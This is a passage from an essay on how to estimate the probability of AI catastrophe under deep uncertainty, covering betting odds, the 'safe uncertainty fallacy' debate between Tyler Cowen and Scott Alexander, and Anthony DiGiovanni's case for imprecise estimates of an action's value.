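Another reader thought that betting gets round this. If somebody makes you bet on a statement but lets you pick the side, then as they change the odds, the point at which you switch sides gives your probability. This method produces a number for any statement that someone could settle. But Ben Chugg, who makes a podcast with Masrani, says that calling a number "my belief" doesn't help, because the question is whether it's accurate. We can't tell that from bets unless we can check many similar ones, as we can with chess games. Chugg still agrees that nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change are real dangers.

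The economist Tyler Cowen appealed to radical uncertainty in a widely read post on his blog *Marginal Revolution* in March 2023. He argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many, and thought that people who argued themselves into expecting it overestimated how predictable the future is. He favoured going ahead with AI, partly because holding back is also dangerous and countries such as China might not hold back.

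The blogger Scott Alexander replied a few days later in a post that called this the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

Cowen compared the dangers of going ahead with AI to the dangers of stopping, which is not quite the same as saying that everything would be fine. But that comparison requires at least a rough forecast of both. If we know nothing about where AI leads, we don't know that stopping is worse, so radical uncertainty can't decide the question.

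Scott Alexander also suggested that if we know nothing about a statement, we should give it a 50% chance. This fails when there are more than two possibilities. An AI might kill everyone, make everyone rich or leave the world much as it is, and these can't all have a 50% chance. If we give each of them a third, somebody can split "make everyone rich" into two versions, and the chance of extinction falls to a quarter. Complete ignorance therefore gives us no reason to choose any particular number, high or low.

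Partial doubt does have a definite effect, which depends on what we would have believed otherwise. Suppose that someone accepts an argument that gives catastrophe a 90% chance. After reading Popper, they decide that there is an even chance that the argument is worthless. If they would have said 10% without the argument, their new estimate is

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 50\%.$$

Now suppose someone else would also have put the chance at 10%, but relied on an argument that it is only 0.1%. The same doubt about that argument raises their estimate to about 5%. Popper's objection can therefore weaken a confident forecast of safety in the same way as a confident forecast of disaster.

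### Consequences that nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about making decisions when we can't list the possible outcomes, gives two grounds for trusting our judgement anyway. We may understand the mechanisms that produce the result, or we may have a record of success in similar cases. For example, biting into a sandwich could carry some danger you have never thought of, but you can trust your judgement that it's safe because you understand sandwiches well and have eaten many of them.

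These would also be our grounds for calling $\delta$ small. For Kasparov's game, we have a long record and a fair understanding of why strong players win. DiGiovanni thinks we have neither for the large-scale effects of superintelligence. The mechanisms are unfamiliar, and people who have tried to improve the far future have often changed their minds about what would help. He quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that someone with the same ambition in the Middle Ages might have backed the violent spread of Christianity and never thought of science.

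DiGiovanni accepts that some people have an impressive record of forecasting politics, where nobody can list every possible cause either, but says that wars and elections depend on fairly familiar human behaviour. When similar forecasters estimate the risk from AI, their answers can differ by several orders of magnitude even after long debate, which would be surprising if their skill carried over.

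His conclusion is mainly about choosing actions. He thinks we should often describe an action's value with a range rather than a single number. Suppose a campaign for AI safety could be worth anything from −10 to +20, and we have no good reason to prefer any figure within that range. If somebody improves the campaign slightly, the range might become −9 to +21, and we still can't say whether the campaign is better than doing nothing. If the campaign and doing nothing had been exactly equal in value, the same improvement would have made the campaign better. He gives the example of early warnings about AI, which seemed clearly worthwhile but may have encouraged people to found the companies that are now racing to build it.

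A reader asked whether this view leaves us unable to say which would do more for the world's welfare over all time, torturing one's own family or giving $100 to an animal charity. DiGiovanni accepted that it does, but added that conscience rules out the torture anyway. The reader thought the effects of most actions fade, so we can compare actions by their near-term effects. DiGiovanni replied that this may fail if a superintelligence could soon set the course of the future permanently, because a small influence beforehand might then never fade.
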